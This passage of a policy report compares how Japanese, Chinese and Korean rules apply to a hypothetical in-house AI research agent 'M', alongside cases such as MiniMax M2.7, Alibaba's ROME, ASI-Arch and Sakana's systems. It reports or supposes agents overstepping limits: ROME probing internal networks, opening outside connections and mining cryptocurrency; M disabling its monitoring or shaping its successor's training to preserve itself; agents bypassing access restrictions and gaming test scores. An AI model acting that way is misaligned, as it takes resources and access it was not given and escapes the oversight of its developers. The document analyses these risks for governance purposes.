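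Several of these measures are designed for models with outside users. The suggested safety tools include watermarks and controls on programming interfaces, which would do little to stop M from damaging an experiment. But under the guidelines, developers should also address unintended behaviour, which could include M deleting files or using computing power it wasn't assigned.

The guidelines set no fixed standard of "appropriate" development. Each organisation decides what to do, based on its own role in society and the AI's characteristics and purpose. The Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a business group, supported this approach in its comments on the draft, but objected to the comment period of only about a week and asked for a month. For M, the lack of a standard means two developers could take very different precautions and both claim to follow the guidelines.

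### Who counts as a developer

総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), the Japanese text of the business guidelines, defines an AI developer as 「AIシステムを開発する事業者（AIを研究開発する事業者を含む）」 (a business that develops AI systems, including one that researches and develops AI). Version 1.2 still includes research, and the definition does not require the business to provide its AI to anyone. South Korea's definition, by contrast, covers those who develop *and provide* AI.

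The developer's role starts with collecting and preparing data and continues through training and checking the model. It also includes post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task or to human preferences. M's company is therefore a developer well before M starts writing code.

The company is also an AI business user, because it uses M in its business. The ministries expect one business to hold several roles at once, and they allow for dividing the roles between departments. 総務省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), the annex, gives the example of a company that builds a tool to help its own group's recruiters screen applications. The AI department is the developer, the systems and personnel-development departments are the provider, and the recruiters are the users.

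Likewise, the team that trained M is the developer, the team that connects it to the company's systems is the provider, and the engineers who give it work are the users. The recommendations for providers can then apply inside the company. For example, a provider should check whether people use the AI in a different setting from the one its developer had in mind. If the training team designed M to suggest code and another team gave it permission to launch experiments, that check should reveal the difference.

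The business guidelines are intended for organisations that develop, provide or use AI in business, although they also describe themselves as useful reading for staff of research institutions. The Article 13 guidelines address research institutions directly, so they matter more if a university builds M.

### What to do before anyone else uses the model

Most of the recommendations to developers concern work that takes place before release:

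- **Data:** collect it properly, handle personal information and protected works lawfully, control access to it before and during training, and check for bias. Developers should also take care to keep pirated copies and other illegal content out.
- **Safety:** aim for performance that holds up in unexpected conditions, and look for ways to limit harm, such as guardrails.
- **Security:** build protection in throughout development, using measures that suit the technology.
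- **Records:** log the development process, and document the data, labelling and algorithms so that a third party can check them as far as possible.
- **Human oversight:** keep the AI controllable by people, with regular and objective monitoring where necessary, name a responsible person, and prepare a response to safety failures.

The recommendation on records would help M's developer the most, because the records could show what M contributed to its successor. The ministries also advise developers to keep enough records to explain their part in an unexpected accident, though they evidently meant accidents further along the supply chain.

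Two footnotes apply to automated AI research more directly than the main text. One advises people who use AI to write code to consider whether the result is safe and secure. The other, on automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), mentions a proposal that anyone approving an AI's judgement should first work out their own reasons for approving it. Under that proposal, an engineer reviewing M's change to a training script would decide what the change ought to do before reading M's explanation. This would catch more mistakes than a quick approval, but it would take longer.

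The developer largely decides how much of this to do. It may consider the AI's purpose, the social context and its own limited resources, so a company that regards M as an office tool could justify a light check. The developer should also consider in advance what effects its AI will have when others provide or use it. A company could read this as advice about future customers and overlook the experiments M is already running.

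### What version 1.2 adds on agents

Version 1.2 defines an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. A footnote adds that limited autonomy is enough. M therefore counts as an agent when it starts a test run, reads the result and chooses the next run. The definition depends on what the system does, so M qualifies even though it works only inside the company.

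The annex to version 1.1 briefly noted the arrival of agents. In slides dated 12 March 2026, the ministries said that agents and AI-controlled machines were spreading, and that members of their expert groups wanted the guidelines to name specific risks and precautions. The new annex includes examples of an agent that books flights, one that handles sales enquiries and a service for building agents. All three are commercial services, and none does research on AI.

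The annex's descriptions of risk are more useful for M. An agent might order goods or delete files when nobody wanted it to, and its connections to other systems give attackers more ways in. The annex also warns that people alone may be unable to monitor very fast interactions between AI systems, and suggests studying ways for AI systems to monitor each other. Thousands of copies of M could easily outpace a human reviewer. But a monitor that was also a copy of M might share the fault it was supposed to detect, so the developer would need to consider using a different model.

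The main text's section for developers has no separate recommendations on agents, so M's developer has to apply the general advice on control, logs and security. According to the minutes of the economy ministry's study group (2026), experts in the group noted on 5 March that the draft's security passage only called for reasonable measures in light of current technology. Because AI can keep working without human involvement, they proposed adding concrete measures such as sandboxing, which confines a system to an isolated environment. They also wanted a basic statement on how to divide responsibility between agents and people.

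The main text published 26 days later has neither. Its security passage still calls for reasonable measures in light of current technology. Those could well include a sandbox for M, but the developer has to reach that conclusion itself. The internal affairs ministry also issued a technical guideline on AI security in March, but it concerns threats to language models, such as outside attacks, rather than a model misusing access its own engineers gave it.

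### The Hiroshima code for the most advanced AI

The business guidelines have a further part for developers of "advanced AI systems", defined as the most advanced ones, including leading foundation models and generative AI. This part comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began after its 2023 summit in Japan. The G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers in October 2023. The definition has no compute threshold, and M would probably meet it because M is stronger than the company's public model and close to the best available.

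The ministries' marked-up comparison of the Japanese text with version 1.1 shows that they weakened the sentence introducing the code. In version 1.1, developers of advanced AI "should comply" with the code (遵守すべきである). Version 1.2 changes this to "desirable to refer to" (参照することが望ましい). The change has no legal effect, because the guidelines were never binding. It may just reflect that the code is voluntary, but it makes it easier for a developer that follows only parts of the code to answer criticism.

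Version 1.2 also replaces short summaries of the code's 11 actions with much fuller text, which brings a list of risks into the main part of the guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers should pay attention to weapons, cyberattacks and interference with critical infrastructure, and to risks from models "self-replicating" or training other models, which is M's job. South Korea's ethics principles have no equivalent.

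The code does not specify how to test for that risk. A useful test would check whether M stays within its instructions, for instance whether it changes a successor's training data without permission or uses a training run to preserve its own behaviour. Testing whether M can train another model would make little sense, since the company built M to do so.

#### Testing before deployment

Under the code's first action, developers should identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development. They should combine internal tests with independent external ones, and use methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should run these tests in a secure environment and at several points in the life cycle, especially before deployment and market release. Developers should also keep track of the data, processes and decisions involved.

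The code lists deployment and market release separately, and a company can deploy a model to its own engineers without putting it on the market. If deployment includes such internal use, M's developer should test M before the six months of in-house use begin. The code doesn't define deployment as including internal use, so a company could argue that the word means only providing a model to customers. But the first action covers development as a whole, so that argument would at most change the date of one test.

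The code's action on security also fits M. Under it, developers should protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data, keep the weights in a secure environment with restricted access, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. The drafters were presumably thinking of employees who steal secrets, but M has an employee's access, and a developer could monitor its accounts in the same way.

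#### Reporting incidents

Under the code, developers should share information about safety risks and incidents, including dangerous abilities, intended or not, with other organisations and, where appropriate, public authorities. If a test showed that M could break into well-defended systems, the code would encourage the developer to share that finding before any harm occurred. China's incident rules and South Korea's draft notice would probably not require a report at that point.

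The code sets no deadline and lets developers decide what is appropriate to share. It also allows companies to protect their intellectual property. South Korea's draft covers fewer events but gives companies much less freedom over them.

M's attempt to disable its monitoring is a less certain case. The code mentions attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards, but "AI actors" refers to people and organisations. The developer would have to treat M's behaviour as a safety risk or a dangerous ability instead, which seems reasonable.

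The code's provisions on public reporting are narrower. They call for transparency reports on significant new releases, covering safety evaluation results, the system's limits and red-teaming findings. M would not be released during its six months in-house, so the public would receive no such report in that time.

### Reports to the OECD

The G7 agreed on a reporting framework for the code in December 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has run the framework since February 2025. A developer checks its own conduct against the code and submits answers, which the OECD publishes online. Participation is voluntary, but the Japanese ministries expect developers that follow the code to take part.

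By March 2026, 25 organisations had filed reports, including nine Japanese companies. Those nine may not all be building models like M. The ministries note that providers can answer most of the questions too, so a company that builds services on someone else's model could also file.

The ministries say participants have reported internal benefits, including better cooperation between teams and a way to compare their governance with international standards. These benefits would help M's developer, whose safety staff may know less about M than the engineers who use it every day. Preparing the answers could at least prompt someone to ask which unreleased models the company relies on.

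Outsiders would learn less, because the developer writes the report itself and could describe its general testing policy accurately without mentioning M. A reader might learn that the company tests its models before deployment but not whether "deployment" includes use by its own staff.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

The Japanese government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry describe its purpose as studying standards and guidance for safer AI, methods for evaluating safety, and relevant technology and cases. AISI has published a guide to what developers should evaluate, a guide to red-teaming and an evaluation tool, and it works with similar institutes abroad.

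M's developer could use all of these before release. It could also invite AISI to test M, if the two agreed on access and confidentiality. But the ministries do not list the testing of companies' unreleased models among AISI's activities, and the AI Promotion Act gives officials no power to demand a model. AISI therefore has no evident way under either the Act or the guidelines to examine M without the developer's consent.

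Another public body, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, is developing a platform to evaluate the safety and reliability of language models. Better tools would make voluntary tests cheaper and their results easier to compare, but developers would still decide whether to run them. The amendments to the Act outlined in November 2026 would also give AISI a larger role.

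### Why a company might follow guidance without penalties

A company's best reason to apply the guidelines to M is that doing so could help protect its directors from liability. Clifford Chance explains that if an AI incident or dispute occurs, having followed the Article 13 guidelines would count in the directors' favour in an assessment of whether they fulfilled their duties. Suppose M breaks into a hospital's network and the company has to pay for the damage. Directors who had approved a risk assessment, limited M's access and kept logs could cite those steps in court, and would be easier to defend than directors who had ignored official advice on all three.

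This incentive depends on the damage M might do, so it applies whether or not the company sells M. But it works only if directors believe that M could cause serious harm and that others would find out. If M only ruins a month of experiments, the company can absorb the loss without telling anyone.

Contracts give weaker support. The business guidelines advise the parties involved with an AI system to settle by contract who is responsible for what. A customer could make compliance with the guidelines a condition of buying the chatbot, but M has no customers. A data supplier or the owner of the computing cluster would have more influence, because the supplier could forbid the use of its data to train M and the owner could insist on security measures for every model that runs on the cluster.

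Government procurement likewise concerns the AI that a ministry buys. Officials also promote the Article 13 guidelines among organisations that use AI. On 3 March 2026, for example, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about them. A hospital that knows the guidelines may ask better questions about a diagnostic tool, but hospitals, like ministries, aren't buying M.

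A company can also follow nearly all of this guidance in secret. Developers should document their data and algorithms in a form that others could check, but according to a note in the business guidelines, they need not disclose everything they document. The information they give people outside the company need only be reasonable in scope, and they may protect trade secrets. M's developer could therefore test the model thoroughly and keep excellent records without showing them to anyone.

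The guidelines therefore give careful companies a useful checklist, but a careless company can ignore them without officials noticing. The government cannot easily tell which companies are careful while M is in-house, and it would learn little about companies that do not file OECD reports from the good results of those that do.

The guidance can change quickly, however. According to One Asia Lawyers, the second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, commits the government to constantly reviewing the whole system, including the Act. The ministries treat the business guidelines as a "living document" and revised them in March 2025 and March 2026. Without waiting for parliament, they could recommend that developers tell AISI about powerful in-house models, though developers would still be free to decline.

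## Automated AI research at Chinese, Korean and Japanese developers

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says that before it released its M2.7 model, an internal version ran experiments, fixed code and rewrote some of its own tools, much as in the invented example of M. Other evidence from the three countries is thinner. Universities and Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, have published experiments on automated AI research, and a team linked to Alibaba has reported an agent that took unauthorised actions during training. Nearly all the reported figures come from the people who built the systems.

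### MiniMax's M2.7

MiniMax announced its M2.7 model on 18 March 2026 (CnTechPost, *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities*, 2026). The company said in the announcement that an internal version of the model built a research harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working instructions. MiniMax's reinforcement-learning team, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, uses the harness in its daily work.

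A researcher starts by discussing an idea with the agent. The agent then reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. While the experiment runs, it reads the logs, looks for faults, corrects the code and runs quick tests. Researchers step in for important decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 does 30–50% of this workflow.

That figure is hard to interpret. The announcement describes it as a share of the workflow, while the company's technical report from May, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes it as a share of the "daily iteration workload". Neither specifies whether this means steps, staff hours or something else. An agent could do half the steps but save researchers little time if those steps were quick. The figure also describes one team, so it may not hold for the rest of MiniMax's research.

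In another experiment, MiniMax gave M2.7 more freedom, asking it to improve a model's programming results by changing the harness around that model. M2.7 analysed failures, planned a change, edited the code, ran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. It repeated this for more than 100 rounds without human help, and results on the company's internal tests improved by 30%. It found better settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, wrote more specific instructions and added a check that stops the agent from repeating itself.

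These are useful engineering changes, but they did not change the model's weights, so MiniMax's term "self-evolution" overstates the result. Neither account mentions a separate set of tests for the final measurement, so some of the gain may come from tuning the harness a hundred times on the same questions. The team's daily work is closer to what M does, because in that work M2.7 corrects code and settings in live training runs, and these corrections affect the resulting model's weights.

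The third result is easier to compare with those of other models. MiniMax entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE Bench Lite, a test set published by OpenAI, and gave it 24 hours per run. Over three runs, it won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, up from 51.5% for the previous model, M2.5. The announcement ranks M2.7 behind only two other models, but the table in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* shows a third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ahead of it. The competitions cover the usual stages of machine learning, but each needs only a single graphics processor, so the results are weak evidence of M2.7's ability to manage a large training run.

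M2.7 is also small relative to the training-compute threshold for South Korea's safety duty. The M2 series has 9.8 billion active parameters, and MiniMax pre-trained it on 29.2 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts that at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding later training. The Korean threshold is nearly 60 times higher. If MiniMax's account is right, a model trained with far less compute than the threshold can do much of a research team's routine work.

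Neither account specifies how long the internal version was in use, which company systems it could reach or which of its actions needed approval. According to the technical report, people review major decisions, and the agent can continue "bounded analysis" between reviews. The report also lists "safety guardrails" in the harness but does not describe them. MiniMax has published M2.7's weights, so outsiders can test how well it codes, but they can't tell from the weights how much of the company's research it did. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* is suitably cautious about the claim. MiniMax expects later systems to coordinate data, training and evaluation without people.

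### Models that make training data

Developers also use models to make training material for other models, a less dramatic form of automated AI research that the technical reports describe in more detail. MiniMax collects code changes from GitHub and has an agent turn each one into a task that runs in its own isolated environment. A model also checks whether the task's tests match the problem description and adds missing information. The model in training is rewarded for passing the tests, so an error by the models that prepared the task could teach it the wrong behaviour.

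*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to Alibaba, describes a similar process for ROME, a coding agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. One stage of ROME's training used about 300 billion tokens of examples from stronger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude. To filter its agent data, the team used simple rules to remove malformed examples, a language model to judge whether each solution addressed the problem, and software to run the solution and see if it worked. Human experts then inspected a sample, so nobody read most of the examples before ROME was trained on them.

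The use of Claude here shows that a developer can automate some of its research with a competitor's model. A rule on internal research models would not cover this, because the developer using the model did not build it.

Similar detail about DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi is hard to find. They may well use models in the same ways, but it is unclear how much of their research those models do.

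### The ROME incident

During reinforcement learning, ROME took several actions that were neither requested nor needed for its tasks. It tried to reach parts of the internal network, opened a connection to a computer outside the company and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

The team found out from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. At first the team suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations returned over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started the actions itself.

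The team first learned of the problem from an ordinary security product, not from the training curves it would normally watch. It then used detailed logs to trace the cause. A developer with a firewall but poor logs might have blocked the traffic and blamed a hacker.

The team interprets the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely while rewarding it for results. That is plausible, but mining cryptocurrency does not obviously help an agent pass coding tests, and the team does not explain what ROME gained from it. Its account of the incident also omits the dates, the number of episodes and the amount of computing power lost. Outsiders therefore can't rule out other causes, such as malicious code in a training task.

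The report also describes a sandbox system that limits each agent's network access. It is unclear whether those limits failed during the incident or whether the team added some of them afterwards. The team responded by building training tasks with hidden hazards and adding examples of safe behaviour. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

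The team disclosed the incident voluntarily, in a section on safety training data deep in a long technical report. The report first appeared in December and was revised in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Axios covered the incident on 7 March 2026 and received no immediate response from the team or Alibaba. Semafor published *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) two days later.

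The incident also appears in a public database, but the entry, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. All of these accounts are ultimately based on the team's own report, and none is an independent investigation.

ROME was learning to write software, not doing AI research. Its case still matters for M because the trouble began during training, before any engineer had used the finished model in-house, so even a safety test on the first day of internal use would have come too late.

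### ASI-Arch and automated architecture search

Academic work shows more clearly how automated AI research is done, because the researchers publish their methods. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that designs parts of language models. Most of the team are at universities and research institutes in Shanghai. The paper was originally titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title.

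ASI-Arch works on linear attention, a variant of the mechanism that language models use to relate words to each other. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation in the standard mechanism but only doubles it in linear attention. One part of the system proposes a design and writes the code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The system also draws on about 150 notes from some 100 research papers.

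The search narrowed the designs in three stages:

- ASI-Arch tried 1,773 designs in tiny models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, an existing design by human researchers.
- The team retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what it calls state-of-the-art results.
- It then trained the best five with 1.3 billion parameters.

The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours. The best design averaged 52.01 across 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, a rival design made by humans, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, so Xu and colleagues describe their gain as nearly three times as large.

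The paper's own tables weaken that claim. The best design gained 1.52 points on the eight tests that had also guided the search, but only 0.25 on six new ones. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by just 0.07 points overall. All five trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. A fairer comparison would give every design the same amount of computing, and DeltaNet might then make up some or all of the difference. It is also unknown whether any of the gains would hold in a commercial model, which can be hundreds of times larger.

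Few of the ideas were new. The team used a language model to classify the source of each part of a design, and in the 105 successful designs it attributed only 6.6% of the parts to original thinking and the rest to the papers or earlier experiments. A company could still find the system useful, since much human research also combines known ideas, and the system can keep trying combinations as long as the company pays for the hardware.

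A faulty design can let a model see the words it is supposed to predict, which makes its results look misleadingly good. ASI-Arch therefore discarded any design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, and later checked that changing the end of a text did not affect how the model processed the beginning. M's developer would need similar checks, because a research model rewarded for good results may find ways to get them without improving anything.

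The main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, so it did not depend on a model the researchers had built. They later repeated a shorter version twice with China's DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the two runs produced similar results. These repeats support the method, but the same team carried them out. The team has published the code and all 105 designs, so others can check the work.

Training all 1,773 tiny models in ASI-Arch took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula, or two millionths of the Korean threshold. Counting trial runs toward the total would make no practical difference for a search of this size.

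### Sakana AI's research systems

Sakana AI's best-known system, the AI Scientist, carries out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Scientist proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. The system uses existing language models for each step. The team includes researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia.

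The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

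This is the best independent evidence from the three countries, since the reviewers were outsiders and did not know what they were judging. The result is still modest, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the system produces acceptable papers less often than the one-in-three acceptance rate suggests. Lu and colleagues list naive ideas, faulty code, a lack of rigour and invented or inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

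They also argue that the papers improve as the underlying language models do. That finding depends on an automated reviewer, another AI system, which predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. On papers from 2025 its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it approved 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. The upward trend may be real, because the same reviewer scored every paper, but its leniency makes its rating of recent papers as close to workshop standard less reliable.

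The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana developed with UBC researchers, is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new version and archives successful versions so that later ones can build on them. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* reports that this more than doubled the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, raising it by 30 percentage points.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains that the agent could not change the procedure that maintains the archive and selects which agents to develop further. Later systems have loosened that limit. Hyperagents, for example, can also edit the procedure by which it makes improvements, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes.

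Some of Sakana's other work could be used directly in building new models. Its ShinkaEvolve system, for example, produced a new training rule for spreading work among the parts of a large model. The company has since opened a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces its successor. Sakana thinks this can work without the largest computing clusters and sees that as Japan's opportunity.

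But the published systems mostly improve programs and experiments around existing models. Sakana's plan leaves agents that write and verify their underlying models to a later phase. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), UBC's Shengran Hu describes a self-improving AI Scientist as a possibility.

Sakana also reports faults in its self-improving systems. Some changes raised test scores but failed in real use, and some agents found ways around their limits. The company calls these problems central to its work. Its account is more candid than MiniMax's announcement but gives no figures for how often the problems occur.

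### What outsiders can check

The four systems leave different decisions to people and offer outsiders different kinds of evidence.

| System | What the AI works on | What people still control | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Experiments, training code and its own harness | Goals and major decisions | The published weights, but not the internal work |
| ASI-Arch | Designs for small language models | The research topic and the scoring rule | The code and the 105 designs |
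| AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and papers | Selection of the best outputs | Blind reviews of three papers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own agent code | The procedure for selecting agents | The published method |

Of the four, only M2.7 is known to have been used as an internal research model at a company that sells AI, and it is also the hardest to check. The academic projects are more open but less like M, because they ran on existing models and none was part of the daily work of building a commercial model.

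Of the three countries, South Korea has the least public evidence of automated AI research. LG, Naver, SK Telecom and Upstage all build language models, but accounts from them like MiniMax's are hard to find. A state-funded "AI scientist" that searches for new drugs or battery materials would not count as evidence, because it would not be helping to build AI.

A company's silence about using its models in AI research is weak evidence of whether it does so. MiniMax promoted M2.7 by publicizing the model's role in its own development, but another developer might treat the same practice as a trade secret. Outsiders would need to know which unreleased models a company uses, what those models may do without approval and how often they have exceeded their permissions. No developer in the three countries is known to publish all of this regularly.

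### Voluntary commitments

Some developers have made safety promises that could apply before release. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. Companies usually test models before release, so the testing promise might cover M, but a company could keep it and still let M start training runs unattended.

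The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is closer to M's case. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross, and the risks it covers include loss of control. In a companion study, the laboratory tested models for several risks, including uncontrolled AI research and development, and no model crossed the yellow line for that risk. This is reassuring about the models tested in 2025, but it does not cover M2.7 or models that companies have kept to themselves. The framework is also a proposal, so it would limit MiniMax or Alibaba only if they adopted it.

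South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu joined international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. That wording can cover a model kept for internal research from the start, but each company decides what is appropriate.

Naver published its safety framework the following month. It plans to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their abilities increase sixfold. On this schedule, a model like M would be assessed about twice during six months in-house. A fixed schedule suits internal research models better than a test tied to release, because the assessments continue even if the company never releases the model. The public would still depend on Naver to report the results.

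Sakana has promised to publish its research on self-improvement openly, including negative results, and to design its systems from the start with safeguards that others can verify. Because the promise covers the research itself, it clearly applies before release. It doesn't mention reporting incidents, so Sakana could keep the promise without disclosing an event like ROME's.

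## Five situations compared under the three countries' rules

The same model can fall under one country's AI law and outside another's, depending mainly on who outside the company receives it. In the table, the developer is assumed to have built the model itself and to already run a public chatbot on an older model. The Chinese column shows the result under the 2023 generative AI measures, except in the last row, which applies the rules on cybersecurity incidents. Chinese ethics review is separate and could apply in every row, since it begins at the research stage.

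| Situation | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research model that the company never releases | Outside the measures (Article 2) | Disputed above 10^26 FLOP (Article 32); no duty below it, because the other duties require provision (Articles 31 and 34) | Covered, but only by a duty to cooperate (Article 7) |
| M, used in-house for six months and then launched | Outside until launch (Article 2), then duties on training data and usually a security assessment (Articles 7 and 17) | Disputed before launch above 10^26 FLOP (Article 32); notices and labels from launch (Article 31) | Covered from the planning stage (Article 7) |
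| A research agent shared only with an affiliate | Probably outside (Article 2) | Probably covered, because another corporation receives it (Article 2(7)); safety duty above 10^26 FLOP (Article 32) | Covered (Article 7) |
| Weights published, with no hosted service | Probably outside, but disputed (Article 22) | Publisher probably counts as a developer (Article 2(7)) | Covered (Article 7) |
| An agent in an internal run that reaches outside computers | Report within four hours if the harm is serious enough (definition of an incident in the reporting measures) | Report within 24 hours of learning of harm, only above 10^26 FLOP (Article 32; draft notice, Article 8) | No duty to report, though officials may study the case and ask questions (Article 16) |

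China's rules treat a model differently once the mainland public gets access to it. South Korea's do so once another person or company receives the model, and possibly earlier if its training has passed 10^26 FLOP. Japan's treatment hardly changes, because Article 7 covers in-house use from the start but requires little.

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park 2026) groups China and Japan as countries that fit their rules to particular uses of AI, and puts South Korea with the EU, which applies one set of rules across many uses. That grouping works for chatbots and loan decisions but is misleading for internal research models, because China's main measures exempt research, while Japan's Act has research in its title.

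### Where the answer is disputed

The most consequential dispute is over how South Korea treats M before launch. Park's translation of Article 32 does not mention providing the AI system to anyone. Neither does the definition of an AI system in CSET's translation. That definition depends on what the system infers and how autonomously it works, so M meets it from its first day in-house.

Park also describes how the science ministry has divided the Act's duties between the two kinds of operator, and this division favours M's developer. The ministry assigns the safety duty to developers, meaning those who develop and provide AI. Under its guideline on identifying high-impact AI, a company that uses AI internally to develop products or services for its own business is not an AI-using operator. That fits M better than the exclusion for testing and experiments that Eichen mentions, because M is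 used to help develop the next chatbot. But the company is still a developer because of its present chatbot, so whether the safety duty covers M still depends on whether the company-based or the model-based reading is right. The question does not arise if M is below 10^26 FLOP, and for a larger model the ministry could settle it with a sentence in its notice.

The affiliate's case depends on corporate structure, and the ministry's guidelines give it an odd result. In Park's example, a company buys hiring software and uses it to choose staff. The guidelines class that company as a "user", so the Act protects it from the software's developer but gives the job applicants little protection. By the same logic, an affiliate whose engineers run a research agent is a user and has no duties, even if it decides which systems the agent can reach. Any duties fall on the company that built the agent,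 which may not see how the affiliate uses it.

Whether the Chinese central government's measures cover published weights depends on a phrase in Article 22. In the English translation, a provider may offer generative AI services through programming interfaces "and other means". An official could treat a download page as one of those means. The better reading is that the measures require a service, and a file that runs on someone else's computer is not one. However, if the publisher puts a free demonstration beside the download link, and anyone in mainland China can type in a question and get an answer, it is running a service for the public and could be covered.

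In South Korea, the publisher's status is clearer than its duties. The ministry's guidelines expect developers of high-impact AI to give information and training to the companies that build on their models. Park notes that a developer can hardly do this when anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face. Park is a member of South Korea's AI strategy committee, which has asked the ministry to adjust the duties for open-weight models when the company deploying them can be identified.

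A recent American case shows how much the last row depends on the definition of harm. *AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다* (민, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that bypassed access restrictions on government websites to collect public data and posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users outside the company. OpenAI informed the Australian government about three months later. A Chinese developer in the same position could say that collecting public data harmed no network. Posting the images was a data leak, but the developer might argue that 53 images were too few to affect society. In South Korea, posting the images could count as harm to privacy, one of the basic rights in the draft notice, so the developer of a model above the threshold would probably have to report the leak.

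*AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택* (하, 2026) proposes that South Korea extend incident reporting to agents, most of which are too small to fall under Article 32. The proposal includes a voluntary scheme, like those in aviation, through which companies could share near misses without fear of punishment. Such a scheme could collect events like ROME's unrequested connection to an outside computer, which its developers disclosed only in a technical report.

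### What officials could know about M before launch

Suppose the engineers start using M on 1 January and the company launches it on 1 July.

China's April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final Article 17 is narrower but still covers a general chatbot, so the change does little to help M's developer. At the 2023 pace of filings, a company that wanted approval by 1 July would have to file in April.

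The internet regulator could therefore learn of M about halfway through its time in-house, but not of its experiments. If M replaces the model behind a chatbot that already has a filing, the company may only need to amend that filing, also under Article 17, and might do so closer to the launch.

Under the timetable in the 2025 draft notice, the Korean ministry could hear from the developer at about the same time and learn more, because the developer's results would cover risks from M's in-house work. If Article 32 doesn't apply to M, the ministry may not hear from the developer even on 1 July, because Article 31 requires developers to notify users, not officials.

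Japanese officials could ask questions earliest, before training starts, but the company could decline to answer without penalty. Chinese officials find out later but have more leverage, because M's developer needs their cooperation to open its service.

### The case for leaving internal research alone

People who would leave models like M unregulated argue that AI causes harm through its users, that early rules slow down companies that are already behind, and that officials cannot judge an unfinished model.

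The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, takes a position close to the premise about users. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* argues that training compute does not reliably predict risk and asks the National Assembly to remove it from Article 32. Under this proposal, Korea's AI safety institute would instead test deployed models in high-impact sectors, monitor their failures and publish the findings. This would concentrate official effort where most people encounter AI, but it would also remove the only duty in the Act that might cover M before launch.

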